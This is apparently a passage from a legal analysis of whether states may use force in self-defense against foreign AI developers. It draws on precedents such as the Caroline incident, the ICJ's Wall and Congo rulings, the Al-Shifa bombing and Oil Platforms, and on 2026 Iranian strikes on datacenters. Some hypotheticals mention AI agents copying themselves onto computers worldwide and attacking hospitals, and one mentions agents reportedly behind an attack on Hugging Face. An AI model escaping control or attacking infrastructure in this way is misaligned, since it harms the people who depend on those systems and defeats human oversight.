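Supporters of this view often begin with the *Caroline* incident, because the people who threatened Canada in 1837 were private raiders. After a failed rebellion in Upper Canada, rebels and American sympathizers occupied Navy Island, on the Canadian side of the Niagara River, and fired on the Canadian shore. The *Caroline*, a privately owned steamer, brought them men and supplies from New York State. On the night of December 29, a British force crossed the river, boarded the ship at its American dock, set it on fire and let it drift toward Niagara Falls. At least one American died in the attack.

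Britain did not accuse the United States of attacking Canada. Lord Ashburton, the British envoy who discussed the affair with Daniel Webster in 1842, compared the raiders to a man who stands on land you may not enter and hits you with a weapon long enough to reach you, and he asked how long you would have to wait for the authorities there to help. Webster did not reply that only a state's attack could justify self-defense. He wanted proof that warning the people on board would have been useless, that the British could not have waited for daylight, and that they could not have separated the guilty from the innocent. Ashburton thought the facts met this standard but regretted that nobody had apologized at the time, and Webster let the matter rest.

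The Caroline precedent is weaker than its fame suggests. International law did not ban war in 1837, so Webster and Ashburton were not interpreting anything like Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. The ship was only supplying fighters, which might encourage a state that wants to strike a developer, but those fighters were already shooting.

### The Wall opinion

The International Court of Justice has never accepted that a private group's attack alone gives rise to a right of self-defense. In its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall that Israel was building in the occupied West Bank, the court described Article 51 as recognizing self-defense "in the case of armed attack by one State against another State" (paragraph 139). Israel defended the wall as self-defense against terrorism but did not claim that a foreign state was behind the attacks, so the court found Article 51 irrelevant.

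The court's second reason was that the attacks came from territory Israel controlled, which made the situation different from the one the Security Council had in mind when it affirmed the right of self-defense after September 11. If only a state could commit an armed attack, the court would not have needed that distinction. Lawyers who want to limit the opinion to occupied territory rely on this passage.

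Several judges disagreed with the first reason. Rosalyn Higgins objected that the text of Article 51 does not limit self-defense to attacks by states. She traced that limit to the Nicaragua judgment and accepted it, with reservations, as the law at the time. Thomas Buergenthal, the only judge who voted against the court's main findings, also thought that Article 51 did not require the attacker to be a state. Pieter Kooijmans agreed about the text but conceded that states and lawyers had generally read it as the court did for more than 50 years.

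### Uganda's claim against rebels in Congo

The court had a better opportunity to settle the question a year later in Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo (International Court of Justice, 2005), a case between Congo and Uganda. In the summer of 1998, rebels based in eastern Congo stepped up their attacks on Uganda. They carried out five serious attacks in less than two months and killed or abducted many civilians, as Kooijmans (2005) recounts in *Separate opinion of Judge Kooijmans*. Ugandan troops were already operating near the border with Congo's consent. In August they took the towns and airports of Beni, Bunia and Watsa, which went beyond what Congo had agreed to. On September 1 Uganda sent a battalion to the airport at Kisangani, far from the border. It went on to invade an area the size of Germany, according to Simma (2005) in *Separate opinion of Judge Simma*.

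The International Court of Justice found several weaknesses in Uganda's claim of self-defense. Uganda had not reported an attack to the Security Council, as Article 51 requires, and its high command's aims for the operation did not fit the legal idea of self-defense. Uganda also never claimed that Congo's own army had attacked it. The attackers belonged to a rebel group, the Allied Democratic Forces, and the court found no satisfactory proof that Congo's government was involved. In paragraph 146 it concluded that the attacks were not attributable to Congo. In paragraph 147 it held that Uganda therefore had no right of self-defense "against the DRC", the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and that the court did not need to decide whether international law allows self-defense against large-scale attacks by irregular forces.

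Lawyers still argue over that last sentence. Kooijmans thought the court was keeping to its position in the Wall opinion without saying so. An article in JUSTICE, a legal journal sympathetic to Israel, points out that the court could have repeated the Wall opinion if it had regarded the matter as closed. The safest conclusion is that the court refused to let Uganda treat Congo as its attacker and did not decide what Uganda could have done to the rebels alone.

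Kooijmans and Simma would have answered that question in Uganda's favor. Kooijmans saw nothing in Article 51 to stop a victim from defending itself against irregular forces whose attack is as grave as one by a regular army. He thought it unreasonable to deny that right "merely because there is no attacker State". Simma agreed and accused his colleagues of avoiding the issue "by a sleight of hand". He added that since September 2001 governments had been much more receptive to self-defense against terrorist groups than to other attempts to widen Article 51.

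The two judges set limits on the right they recognized. Each would have tested Uganda's response for necessity and proportionality, and each thought that taking the border towns in August might pass, but neither would accept the advance on Kisangani. They also had in mind territory where the government has almost no authority and armed groups do as they like, which does not describe Northern California or Hangzhou.

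### Two rules or one

The traditional view treats self-defense as an exception to the ban on force between states. Tsagourias (2025), in *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors*, argues that it is an independent rule, older than the ban, and that whether violence is an armed attack does not depend on who commits it. The Charter's drafters placed self-defense in a different chapter from the ban, and the court usually considers whether a state acted in self-defense before it considers whether the state broke Article 2(4). On this account, a private group's attack can trigger the victim's right to self-defense even if the group is not capable of breaching the Charter.

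His motive is practical. He concludes that the attribution rules would leave most victims of private armed attacks with no lawful way to defend themselves. He cites Hamas's attacks on Israel on October 7, 2023, as an example, because the available information does not show that any state instructed or controlled Hamas.

The territorial state's rights are the harder problem. Tsagourias accepts that a strike on a private group infringes the sovereignty of the state where the group operates, but he excuses the infringement under Article 21 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which provides that a lawful act of self-defense is not wrongful. However, the International Law Commission wrote that article mainly to cover relations between a victim and the state that attacked it, and its commentary expressly leaves open the effects on third states. A government whose citizens die in a strike on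 a private datacenter can fairly argue that it is a third state. Tsagourias explains how the law could justify the strike, but he needs more evidence of what governments have accepted to show that it does.

### How "unwilling or unable" works

Most governments that claim a right to strike private groups abroad argue that force was necessary because the territorial state would not or could not act, rather than relying on such a theory. The law of neutrality has a similar, older rule that a state at war may sometimes act against its enemy on neutral territory if the neutral state fails to keep the enemy out.

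Two works of 2012 turned this argument into something like a procedure. Ashley Deeks, an American scholar who had been a State Department lawyer, surveyed nearly two centuries of practice in an article in the *Virginia Journal of International Law*. Daniel Bethlehem, formerly the British Foreign Office's chief legal adviser, published a set of principles in the *American Journal of International Law*. Read together, they require the victim to go through roughly these steps:

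1. Establish that a private group has carried out an armed attack or is about to.
2. Seek the territorial state's consent to act on its soil, or its cooperation.
3. Otherwise ask that state to deal with the threat itself, and give it enough time.
4. Assess how much control and capacity it has in the area where the group operates.
5. Assess whether the measures it proposes would work, in light of how it has behaved before.
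6. Use force only if no other effective means is reasonably available, and only as much as the threat requires.

A victim does not always need to take every one of these steps. Under Bethlehem's principles, it need not ask for consent if it has strong grounds to think that asking would undermine the operation, for instance because the territorial state would warn the group. A state that rejects a reasonable and effective plan may count as unwilling. Bethlehem would also allow force against people who take a direct part in attacks by providing material support essential to them. That principle could cover a company that knowingly supplied an attacker with a model built for the attack, but would hardly cover one that sold the attacker an ordinary subscription.

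Deeks wanted these factors to restrain states, because a victim state that follows them has to talk to the other government before using force. But she acknowledged that she had found no case in which a state clearly claimed to follow the test out of legal obligation, which customary law requires. Tsagourias objects that nobody has defined "unwilling" or "unable" or settled what evidence a victim needs, so each state can apply the test to suit itself. He also points out that the doctrine explains when force is necessary but not why a private group's attack gives rise to self-defense. The International Court of Justice would never reach the question of unwillingness if it kept to its position in the Wall opinion.

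### The Syria letters

The campaign against Islamic State was the doctrine's largest test. By mid-2014 the group held much of eastern Syria and was using it as a base for its war in Iraq. Iraq asked for help, and on September 23, 2014, the United States informed the UN that it had begun strikes in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. It relied on Iraq's right of self-defense and its own, and wrote that states must be able to defend themselves when a government is "unwilling or unable" to prevent attacks from its territory. Canada, Turkey and Australia sent letters with similar wording in 2015.

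Other members of the coalition avoided the phrase. Germany and Belgium wrote that Islamic State had taken over part of Syria where the government no longer exercised effective control. This narrower claim requires no judgment about what the government wants, and it could never apply to a developer operating in territory its government effectively controls. Several of the letters stressed that the operations were not directed against Syria.

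Syria answered that its army was fighting Islamic State itself, that it would work with anyone who coordinated with Damascus, and that the letters distorted Article 51. The coalition did not trust President Bashar al-Assad and preferred not to ask him. His government was in one sense willing, but on terms its opponents found unacceptable. Nobody had the authority to decide whether that counted as unwillingness.

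By the usual counts, only about a dozen states have clearly endorsed the doctrine. Russia and Iran condemned the American strikes in Syria. Brazil and Mexico have repeatedly criticized broad readings of Article 51, and Mexico convened an informal Security Council meeting on the subject in February 2021. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 states, maintains that governments should not rewrite or reinterpret Article 51. But India, a member, argued at the 2021 meeting that the source of an attack is irrelevant to the right of self-defense. Iran has justified strikes on Kurdish groups in Iraq with much the same reasoning as the states it criticizes.

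Many governments said nothing about the Syrian campaign. Supporters of the doctrine treat this silence as consent, but states have many reasons to keep quiet when the target is Islamic State, as they did when it was the Taliban. The practice shows that a state can often attack a widely hated armed group without serious diplomatic consequences. This is not enough to establish that most states accept a general rule, and no state has yet relied on the doctrine to justify bombing a software company.

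### The strikes on alleged drug boats

On September 2, 2025, American forces destroyed a boat in the Caribbean and killed 11 people. President Trump said it was carrying drugs for a Venezuelan gang, Tren de Aragua. The strikes spread to the eastern Pacific, and by the end of the year they had killed more than 100 people. In a letter to Congress two days after the first strike, Trump described it as self-defense and said some states in the region were unable or unwilling to deal with the threat from their territories. The administration later notified Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels and that the cartels' actions amounted to an armed attack.

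This argument barely relied on the doctrine. Boats on the high seas are outside any state's territory, so the United States did not need to justify an intrusion. It did need an armed attack, and officials said the drug trade was one, citing the many Americans whom drugs kill each year. This may be the most useful recent government claim for a state that wants to strike a developer, because it treats a private business's dangerous product as an attack on the country where the product does harm. By the same reasoning, a government could say that a foreign company was attacking it by selling a model that helped local criminals shut down hospitals.

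Few outside the administration accepted the reasoning. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said in October 2025 that the strikes violated human rights law, and that nothing the United States had made public showed that the people on board posed an imminent threat to anyone's life. Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, called the killings murder, and France's foreign minister said the operations disregarded international law. The prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago applauded the strikes. Smuggling is a crime, which coast guards had handled for decades by stopping boats and arresting crews. It also does not look much like an attack on the customers, since smugglers depend on repeat sales. Given how other governments reacted to the strikes, a state has little reason to think they would accept the same argument about software.

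### What the victim may hit

The doctrine permits force against the private group and what it uses to attack, but the victim may not bomb the territorial state's army, airfields or ministries, because that state is not the attacker. If the group is an AI developer, the target might be the datacenter that runs the attacking system, or the system itself if the victim could disable it with a cyber operation. Strikes on the company's other offices, or on a datacenter that only trained its next product, would be hard to justify. The law of war also protects civilians, including most of a developer's employees.

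The territorial state may also not be the developer's home state. Developers rent computing power in many countries, so an American company might run the attacking system in a datacenter in the Persian Gulf. The victim state would have to ask the Gulf government to switch the system off. It would also need a good reason for not asking the United States, which might get the company to stop with an informal request.

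States rarely apply the doctrine to rivals that can retaliate. India was an exception in May 2025, when it struck sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir that it linked to militant groups, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India described the strikes as measured and said it had avoided Pakistani military facilities. Pakistan called them an act of war and claimed its own right of self-defense. The two nuclear powers were soon attacking each other's air bases, and the fighting lasted four days. A strike on a datacenter in the United States or China could escalate in the same way, even if the attacker claimed limited aims in its letter to the Security Council.

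### The bombing of the Al-Shifa factory

The closest precedent for a strike on a developer is the American attack on the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, in 1998. On August 7 of that year, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania and killed more than 200 people. On August 20, the United States fired cruise missiles at the factory and at training camps in Afghanistan. The strike on Khartoum destroyed the factory, killed a night watchman and injured several other people.

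On the day of the strikes, the United States reported them to the Security Council as self-defense under Article 51. It described the plant as a facility for producing chemical weapons and wrote that it had acted only after repeatedly trying to persuade Sudan and the Taliban to stop cooperating with Osama bin Laden's organization. This was an early form of the "unwilling" argument.

The main physical evidence was a soil sample that an agent working for the CIA had collected near the plant some months earlier. American officials said the sample contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX, and that EMPTA had no ordinary commercial use. The link to bin Laden was less direct. He had lived in Sudan until 1996, and officials said he had put money into the country's Military Industrial Corporation, which they connected with the plant. Some also suggested that he had a financial interest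 in the plant.

Parts of this account soon proved wrong. Officials had said at first that the plant made no commercial medicines, but it was one of Sudan's main suppliers and had a UN-approved contract to send veterinary medicine to Iraq. When American officials chose the target, they did not know that Salah Idris, a Saudi businessman born in Sudan, had bought the plant about five months before the strike. The United States froze his assets after the attack, then released them in 1999 when he sued. Outside chemists questioned whether a single sample could prove that the plant made EMPTA, since the agent who collected the sample might have contaminated it or the laboratory might have mistaken a pesticide for EMPTA. Tests that Idris commissioned at the site found no trace of the chemical. Press reports later revealed that some American intelligence analysts had doubted the case against the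 plant.

President Clinton and his senior advisers continued to defend the decision. The 9/11 Commission noted in its 2004 report that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment. Nobody has proved that the factory was entirely innocent either, partly because no neutral body ever investigated. Sudan asked the Security Council to send a fact-finding mission, and Arab and African states supported the request, but the United States opposed it and the Council did nothing. The plant's owners sued in the United States, but in 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed their case because it would have required judges to second-guess the president's decision to use force.

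Britain and several other American allies supported the whole operation, while Russia criticized it. The Arab League condemned the attack on Sudan but said much less about the one on Afghanistan. The camps in Afghanistan belonged to the group that had bombed the embassies, while the factory in Sudan had played no known part in the bombings.

In Sudan the United States was acting against a future danger. It feared that a private plant would supply a weapon to Osama bin Laden, who had already shown that he would use one. A state that fears an AI developer would usually have a weaker case, because the developer would have no known customer like him. The state would still have to rely on the same kind of evidence, namely technical signs that intelligence officers collected in secret and that outsiders could not check before the strike. The public record does not suggest that Washington asked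 Sudan to explain or inspect this particular plant. Deeks's steps would have required it to ask unless it had a good reason not to, and an inspection might have exposed the mistakes about the medicines and the owner.

### A developer that has attacked no one

A developer that is only training a model has not attacked anyone, so it does not meet the doctrine's first condition. A host state's unwillingness or inability to act can excuse entering its territory to reach an attacker, but it cannot make a company an attacker. The private groups in these precedents, from the raiders on Navy Island to Islamic State, had already used violence. Even the United States felt that it had to claim it was under attack to justify striking the drug boats.

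Supporters of an early strike could cite Bethlehem on imminence. He lets a victim consider how likely an attack is, how much harm it would do, and whether there will probably be another chance to stop it. These factors, like the argument about a last chance to stop a superintelligence, can justify acting earlier, but only against somebody who is planning violence.

A state in that position might instead plead necessity, a separate excuse in the law of state responsibility. Necessity requires a grave and imminent peril but no attacker. Israel's wall failed this test too. In the Wall opinion, the court required the measure to be the only way to protect an essential interest, and repeated that the state is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions. Necessity also cannot excuse a breach of the most fundamental rules of international law, and the International Law Commission gives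 the ban on aggression as an example. A few writers argue that a small, targeted raid would not be aggression, but a missile strike on a major datacenter would be hard to describe as such a raid.

### Whether the home state is unable

If a developer's executives launched an attack, the victim could rarely claim that the home state was unable to stop them. Under the doctrine, the only question is whether the territorial state can stop the attack, and the ability to shut off the AI may be enough. The American government got two of Anthropic's models withdrawn within hours in June 2026, and any government with working police can cut a datacenter's power.

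Inability is a more realistic claim once a system is outside the developer's control. If agents have copied themselves to computers around the world, or criminals are using a model that anyone can download, the home state may have no way to stop them. Bombing the developer would not stop them either, so it would fail the requirement of necessity. A victim might have better grounds to disable the servers attacking it, wherever they are.

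### Whether disagreement about risk is unwillingness

The argument will therefore usually be about whether the home state is unwilling to act. A government that fears a model might demand that training stop. The home state might reply that it has examined the model, considers the danger small, and will let the work continue with extra safeguards. The first government could call this a refusal to act.

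Calling the developer's home state "unwilling" to stop an attack would stretch the word a long way when the state disputes that there is any attack. In Syria, governments disagreed about who should fight Islamic State and on what terms, but nobody disputed that it was killing people. Governments often live beside risks they would not accept at home. Austria has spent decades objecting to the Czech nuclear plant at Temelín, near its border, and Ireland took Britain to international arbitration over nuclear reprocessing at Sellafield. Neither claimed that its neighbor's different judgment of the risk gave it a right to bomb the plant.

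The Temelín dispute will not reassure a state that believes a runaway superintelligence, unlike a reactor accident, might cause unlimited harm. But the size of the feared harm does not show which government has estimated its probability correctly, and AI specialists disagree widely about that probability. If the more frightened government could treat the other's estimate as unwillingness, whichever state was most pessimistic would have the right to use force, and the United States and China could each apply the rule to the other's developers at the same time.

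The reason for the home state's refusal should still matter. A government that has tested the model, shared its results and offered to let foreign experts check them has done most of what Deeks's steps require, even if the experts are unconvinced. One that refuses to look at the evidence is in a weaker position and may be breaching its duty of due diligence. The worst case is a government whose own officials agree that the model could cause a disaster abroad but let the company continue because they want the lead over their rivals. It would be fair to call that government unwilling to control a danger. Its neighbors could demand that it stop and look for lawful ways to pressure it, but they could not use force in self-defense until somebody attacked them or was about to.

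After an attack, disagreement can amount to unwillingness sooner. If a company's agents are shutting down a neighbor's hospitals every night on the executives' orders, the home state cannot answer a request for help by announcing a six-month review. But if it isolates the datacenter, arrests the executives and lets the victim's engineers confirm that the system is off, the victim no longer needs to use force, even if it would have preferred to see the building destroyed. The case is harder when the home state offers a plan that its own experts think will work but the victim's experts think will fail. Bethlehem's standard is whether the plan is reasonable and effective, and the victim would have to decide that for itself before the next night's attack.

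## Proving the link, with four worked cases

Every test for linking a developer to its home state depends on facts that are hard for outsiders to establish, such as who ran a system, who gave the order and what officials knew. Under international law, the state that uses force is expected to establish these facts. If it blames the wrong government, its own strike is an unlawful use of force.

### The burden of proof in Oil Platforms

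The leading judgment is *Oil Platforms*, a case Iran brought over two American operations during the Iran-Iraq war. On October 16, 1987, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and injured six of its crew. Three days later the US Navy attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf. It attacked more in April 1988, four days after a mine damaged an American warship, the *Samuel B. Roberts*. Both times the United States told the Security Council it was defending itself against Iran.

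In 2003 the International Court of Justice said the United States had to show that Iran was responsible for attacks on it and that those attacks were grave enough to count as armed attacks. The American response also had to be necessary and proportionate, and the platforms had to be legitimate military targets. Iran suggested that Iraq had fired the missile, but the court did not have to decide which country was responsible, because the American claim would fail unless the evidence established that Iran had fired it.

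The American evidence about the missile had many gaps. The court did not find the satellite pictures of alleged Iranian launch sites clear enough. A Kuwaiti officer stated that he had watched the missile pass overhead, but he gave his statement ten years later and had seen neither the launch nor the impact. The Americans had fragments only of other missiles. Three months before the strike, Iran's president had threatened to attack the United States if it did not leave the region, but the court held that a threat does not prove who carried out a later attack. Lloyd's Maritime Information Service and other respected publications had blamed Iran, but the court gave them little weight because it could not tell what they had relied on.

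The evidence about the mine was stronger. Navies searching the area found other mines with serial numbers matching those on mines aboard an Iranian ship. The court called this "highly suggestive but not conclusive", since Iran and Iraq were both laying mines in the Gulf. The court concluded that self-defense did not justify either operation, though Iran lost its own claim on a separate point about trade.

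A state that blames a developer's government for an attack would probably have similar evidence. Traces of a company's model in the control system of a damaged power station would, like a serial number, identify who made the tool but not who used it. The user could be a paying customer, a thief with a stolen password, or, if the developer has published the model, anyone. A chief executive's talk of overwhelming the country's rivals is no better evidence than the Iranian president's threat. And if ten newspapers report that officials secretly direct the company, all ten may be relying on the same anonymous source.

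### How much proof is enough

The court did not explain in Oil Platforms how certain it needed to be, and Judge Higgins complained about this in a separate opinion. Green (2009) argues in *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice* that the standards are still extremely unclear, and that the 2005 judgment on Uganda's war in Congo did not settle them, although some commentators had hoped it would.

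Scholars have found four standards in international cases, according to Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, a report by Chinese and European lawyers. They run from weakest to strongest:

- **Prima facie evidence** is enough to support a claim unless the other side rebuts it.
- **A preponderance of evidence** outweighs the evidence on the other side.
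- **Clear and convincing evidence** makes a claim highly probable.
- **Proof beyond reasonable doubt** leaves no room for rational doubt.

In the Bosnian case, the International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence of genocide, which comes close to the strongest standard. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) suggests that the court's many phrases of this kind may be different wordings of three standards rather than separate tests.

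According to Chen and colleagues, the prevailing view among scholars favors a sliding scale, on which a state needs better evidence for a more severe response. Suppose a government's analysts think it 70% likely that a foreign ministry ordered a company's attack. That might be enough for a diplomatic protest, but if the government bombs the ministry's forces, it accepts a 30% chance of bombing a state that did not order the attack.

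The home state usually has the contracts, messages and computer logs that could settle the matter. Some writers therefore argue that a state should have to prove it was not responsible for an attack that came from its networks. Chen and colleagues find no such rule in current law. The Corfu Channel judgment helps victims somewhat by letting them rely on indirect evidence when the other state controls the territory. But a court might not force a government to open its files. In the Bosnian case, Serbia submitted minutes of its Supreme Defense Council with passages blacked out, and the court declined to order it to produce the full text.

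A state does not have to satisfy a judge before launching a strike. The European lawyers in the group think that international law prescribes no standard of proof at that stage, so the state acts at its own risk. Their Chinese colleagues want the state to meet some minimum standard first, though they concede that nobody has defined one. Both sides accept that a state can incur responsibility for responding against the wrong country. They would probably disagree about a state that identified the right country on poor evidence.

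### Secret intelligence and delay

Evidence of a foreign government's secret orders often comes from informants, intercepted messages and hacked computers. A government that publishes such evidence may lose the source, but if it keeps the evidence secret, everyone else has to take its word. The soil sample from the Al-Shifa factory shows the danger of relying on secret evidence, because outside chemists could question the sample only after the missiles had landed. A court also cannot give weight to evidence it never sees, so a state that is right about who attacked it could still lose its case.

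A state may also have broken the law to get its evidence, for example by hacking into a developer's servers. In the Corfu Channel case, the court condemned Britain's minesweeping but still relied on what the navy had found. The Chinese lawyers argue that a state acting in good faith should not base an accusation on unlawfully obtained evidence, and that a response based on it should not count as lawful. The Europeans answer that the hacking is a separate wrong and does not affect whether the accusation is correct.

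Investigations also take time, and self-defense depends on a present need for force. Finlay and Payne, in *The Attribution Problem and Cyber Armed Attacks*, use the example of the WannaCry ransomware attack, which hit more than 230,000 computers in 150 countries within a day in May 2017. The United States did not blame North Korea until December. A White House adviser explained that the government had needed a lot of time to review classified information, and that being right mattered more than being fast. Finlay and Payne point out that this delay might have ruled out self-defense, even if the attack had been grave enough to justify it.

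An attack by AI agents could take just as long to trace. OpenAI had its own records of the Hugging Face attack and still took about a week to identify its agents as the likely attackers. A foreign government without those records would probably need longer to find the company, and longer still to learn whether an official was involved. The delay matters less if the agents are still attacking, because the need to stop them continues.

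### What cyber practice teaches about public accusations

Governments often accuse one another of cyberattacks without publishing the evidence, using phrases such as "highly likely" or "almost certain" to show how confident they are. Chen and colleagues report that no government that has published its views on international law in cyberspace accepts a legal duty to disclose the evidence behind a public accusation. Russia argues that a state should not publicly blame another without supplying technical evidence. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that such accusations should be substantiated. In Germany's view, there is a practical reason to explain an accusation: other governments are then more likely to accept it and the response.

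A state's freedom to accuse another without showing its evidence does not extend to using force. A false accusation can embarrass the government that makes it, but it may not break any rule if the government does nothing more. The 2015 experts also warned that tracing an operation to a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state. If an attack on a foreign hospital comes from an American company's datacenter, the victim state can announce this and demand an explanation from Washington, but it has not yet shown that the United States attacked it.

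Finlay and Payne would vary the legal test with the remedy the victim state seeks. A state that wants to use force would have to meet a strict test of attribution, because a mistake could start a war. A state that wants compensation or takes countermeasures could hold another state liable merely because the attack came from its territory. They think this would encourage governments to help with investigations. They admit that some victims will retaliate secretly if they have no chance of meeting the strict test.

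Their proposal has some appeal for AI, because after a first incident the victim mainly needs the home state to preserve the developer's logs and hand them over. But it would be new law, and it would let a victim take countermeasures against a state that had done everything it reasonably could. A duty to cooperate in the investigation would serve much of the same purpose without that unfairness.

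### Iran's claims against American technology companies

In 2026, Iran accused American technology companies of helping its enemies fight and bombed some of their buildings. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran on February 28. On March 1, Iranian drones struck two Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterward, possibly by a drone aimed at something else.

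Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards attacked the Amazon data centers "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities, as quoted in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. Just Security objects that an attacker must establish a building's role before bombing it. According to The Intercept, the aim was to highlight that role, which would at least mean that Iran thought it knew what the data centers did.

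Analysts could verify that the Pentagon buys cloud services from Amazon, but not that any army was using these buildings. American rules normally require contractors to keep military data in the United States or on Defense Department premises. According to Just Security, if the military used the sites, it was more likely to be running AI tools than storing data, because time-sensitive operations need computers nearby. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) also found no public information to support Iran's claim. It reports that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two datacenters in Tehran on March 5.

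On March 11 Tasnim, a news agency close to the Revolutionary Guards, published a list of dozens of sites in the region belonging to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies, under the label "Enemy Technology Infrastructure". The New Republic's *Iran to Target Tech Companies Like Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* quotes the agency's explanation that the war was becoming an "infrastructure war" and that Iran's legitimate targets were expanding with it. That explanation describes the war in general and does not connect any listed site with military activity.

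The Guards made a more direct accusation on March 31, calling American communications and AI companies "the main element in designing and tracking assassination targets", according to Ada Derana's *Iran threatens to target American tech firms if more leaders are killed* (2026). American and Israeli forces had killed Iran's supreme leader on the first day of the war and other senior officials since. The Guards threatened to destroy company facilities in return for every further assassination. NDTV's *Strikes To Begin Today* names 18 companies, including Apple, Boeing and J.P. Morgan. Amazon is not among them, although Iran had already bombed its datacenters. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* also names G42, an Emirati AI company.

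The Intercept writes that American forces reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude to speed up their airstrikes on Iran, so the accusation was not absurd. But Anthropic is not on the list either, and the reported statement gives no evidence of what each of the 18 companies did. In any case, self-defense would not cover a promise to destroy a facility for each killing, because it allows force to stop an attack but not to punish one.

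A ceasefire stopped the fighting in April, but an American naval blockade continued. On November 27 Iran's Mehr news agency published an AI-generated video of the offices of Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX exploding, according to iefimerida's *«Μετάνοια ή καταστροφή»* (2026). Three days later Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened American companies' datacenters across the Middle East if the United States resumed military action. Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East* reports that he meant sites still under construction. He had told CNN that Iran had drawn up a list of American economic targets in the region, according to TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad* (2026).

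Rezaei gave an economic reason. "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet," he said in the interview quoted in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026). He predicted a crisis worse than that of 1929. In March Iran had at least claimed that its targets served a military purpose, but Rezaei mentioned no such purpose in his reported threat.

### Military objectives in an existing war

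Iran did not need to show that Amazon's conduct was attributable to the United States to treat a datacenter as a target. Once states are at war, the test under the law of armed conflict is whether the building is a military objective. A building meets that test if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. As Just Security explains, a contract between the owner and an army is not enough, because the particular building has to serve the army. A private datacenter that runs an army's targeting software qualifies, but a datacenter that only stores personnel files on civilian park rangers does not, even if the rangers work for the government.

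The building's use at the time of the strike matters more than its history. Claude was built partly with 500,000 chips in an Amazon datacenter in Indiana, according to The Intercept. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told the publication that this history would not make the site a target. It might become one if engineers were using it to improve a model that the military was using in the war. The unfinished datacenters in Rezaei's threat would qualify only if a military was going to use them, and Just Security says a speculative contribution is not enough. Most lawyers do not accept damage to an enemy's economy as a sufficient reason for a strike. The United States takes the broader view that objects sustaining an enemy's war effort can also count as targets, and Iran might cite that view against it.

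Under the prevailing view, an attacker who doubts whether a datacenter is a military objective must treat it as civilian. When a datacenter serves both an army and the public, the United States and Israel regard the whole building as a military objective. The International Committee of the Red Cross would still count harm to the civilian servers inside when assessing whether the damage is excessive. Moffet and Travers go further and think that bombing a shared datacenter may be indiscriminate, because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers.

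None of this settles whether Iran was entitled to use force in the Emirates or Bahrain at all, which Just Security leaves aside. The same question arises when a state bombs a foreign developer in peacetime. The strike may start a war in which the law on military objectives applies, but complying with that law does not establish the prior armed attack that self-defense requires.

### Four invented developers

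The following companies differ in their ties to their home states:

- **Developer A** is privately owned. It has defense contracts, and its government can veto the release of its models.
- **Developer B** belongs mostly to its founder, who controls it. A state fund holds 2% and is the only outside investor with a vote.
- **Developer C** is wholly state-owned but sells commercial models under its own managers.
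- **Developer D** is privately owned. It builds and runs an offensive cyber system to a ministry's orders, and officials approve each operation.

Suppose each company trains a model that alarms a foreign government. Later, somebody uses the model to shut down that country's power grid and hospitals, and hundreds of people die. At A, B and C, the executives order the attack for the company's own purposes, without instructions from any official. At D, the ministry has approved the operation. The table covers the tests one by one.

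| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State organ | No. It is a private company. | No. The state has kept it as a separate company. | No. It is a contractor. |
| Complete dependence | No. It can refuse government business. | No. The founder makes the decisions. | No, while its managers run it independently. | Perhaps, if the ministry makes all its decisions. |
| Governmental powers | No. Its contracts give it no power to attack. | No. It has no such powers. | No. It needs none to sell models. | Only if the law has authorized it to carry out attacks. |
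| Instructions, direction or control | No. A veto on releases did not direct the training or the attack. | No. The founder can outvote the fund. | No, unless the state used its ownership to order the act. | Yes. The ministry ordered the system and approved the attack. |
| Overall control | No. It has no armed unit whose actions the state helps plan. | No, for the same reason. | No. Ownership is not military planning. | Probably, if its cyber unit counts as an organized armed group. |
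| Substantial involvement | No. The state did not help send the attackers. | No. Holding shares is not sending attackers. | No. Owning the company is not enough. | Probably for the attack, because officials approved it. |
| Adoption | Only if the state later claims the attack as its own. | Only if the state later claims the attack as its own. | Only if the state later claims the attack as its own. | Not needed. |
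| Failure to prevent | A breach if officials ignored clear warnings. | A breach if officials ignored clear warnings. | A breach if officials ignored clear warnings. | Not needed, because the state took part. |
| Harboring | Disputed, and only if the state shelters the attackers. | Disputed, and only if the state shelters the attackers. | Disputed, and only if the state shelters the attackers. | Not needed. |
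| Unwilling or unable | A disputed basis for force against the company if the state will not stop it. | The same. | The same. | Not needed. |
| **Result for training** | Private conduct, and no armed attack. | Private conduct, and no armed attack. | The company's own conduct, and no armed attack. | The state's conduct if the ministry ordered it, but no armed attack. |
| **Result for the attack** | A private attack. | A private attack. | The company's attack, not the state's. | An armed attack by the state. |

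### Developer A: what the veto proves

A's victim will point out that officials examined the model and allowed its release. The clearance may be evidence of what officials knew, and there would be less such evidence if they had never examined the model. It was not an instruction to attack anyone. But if the officials' tests showed that the model could shut down a power grid, and they cleared it without asking for safeguards, the victim has a strong complaint that the state failed to prevent harm.

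The victim should check A's defense contracts, because one of them may place A's engineers inside a military cyber command, whose attacks count as the state's. It also has to find out which of A's teams carried out the attack, since the same model may be running both in the military unit and on the company's commercial servers.

### Developer B: what the fund knew

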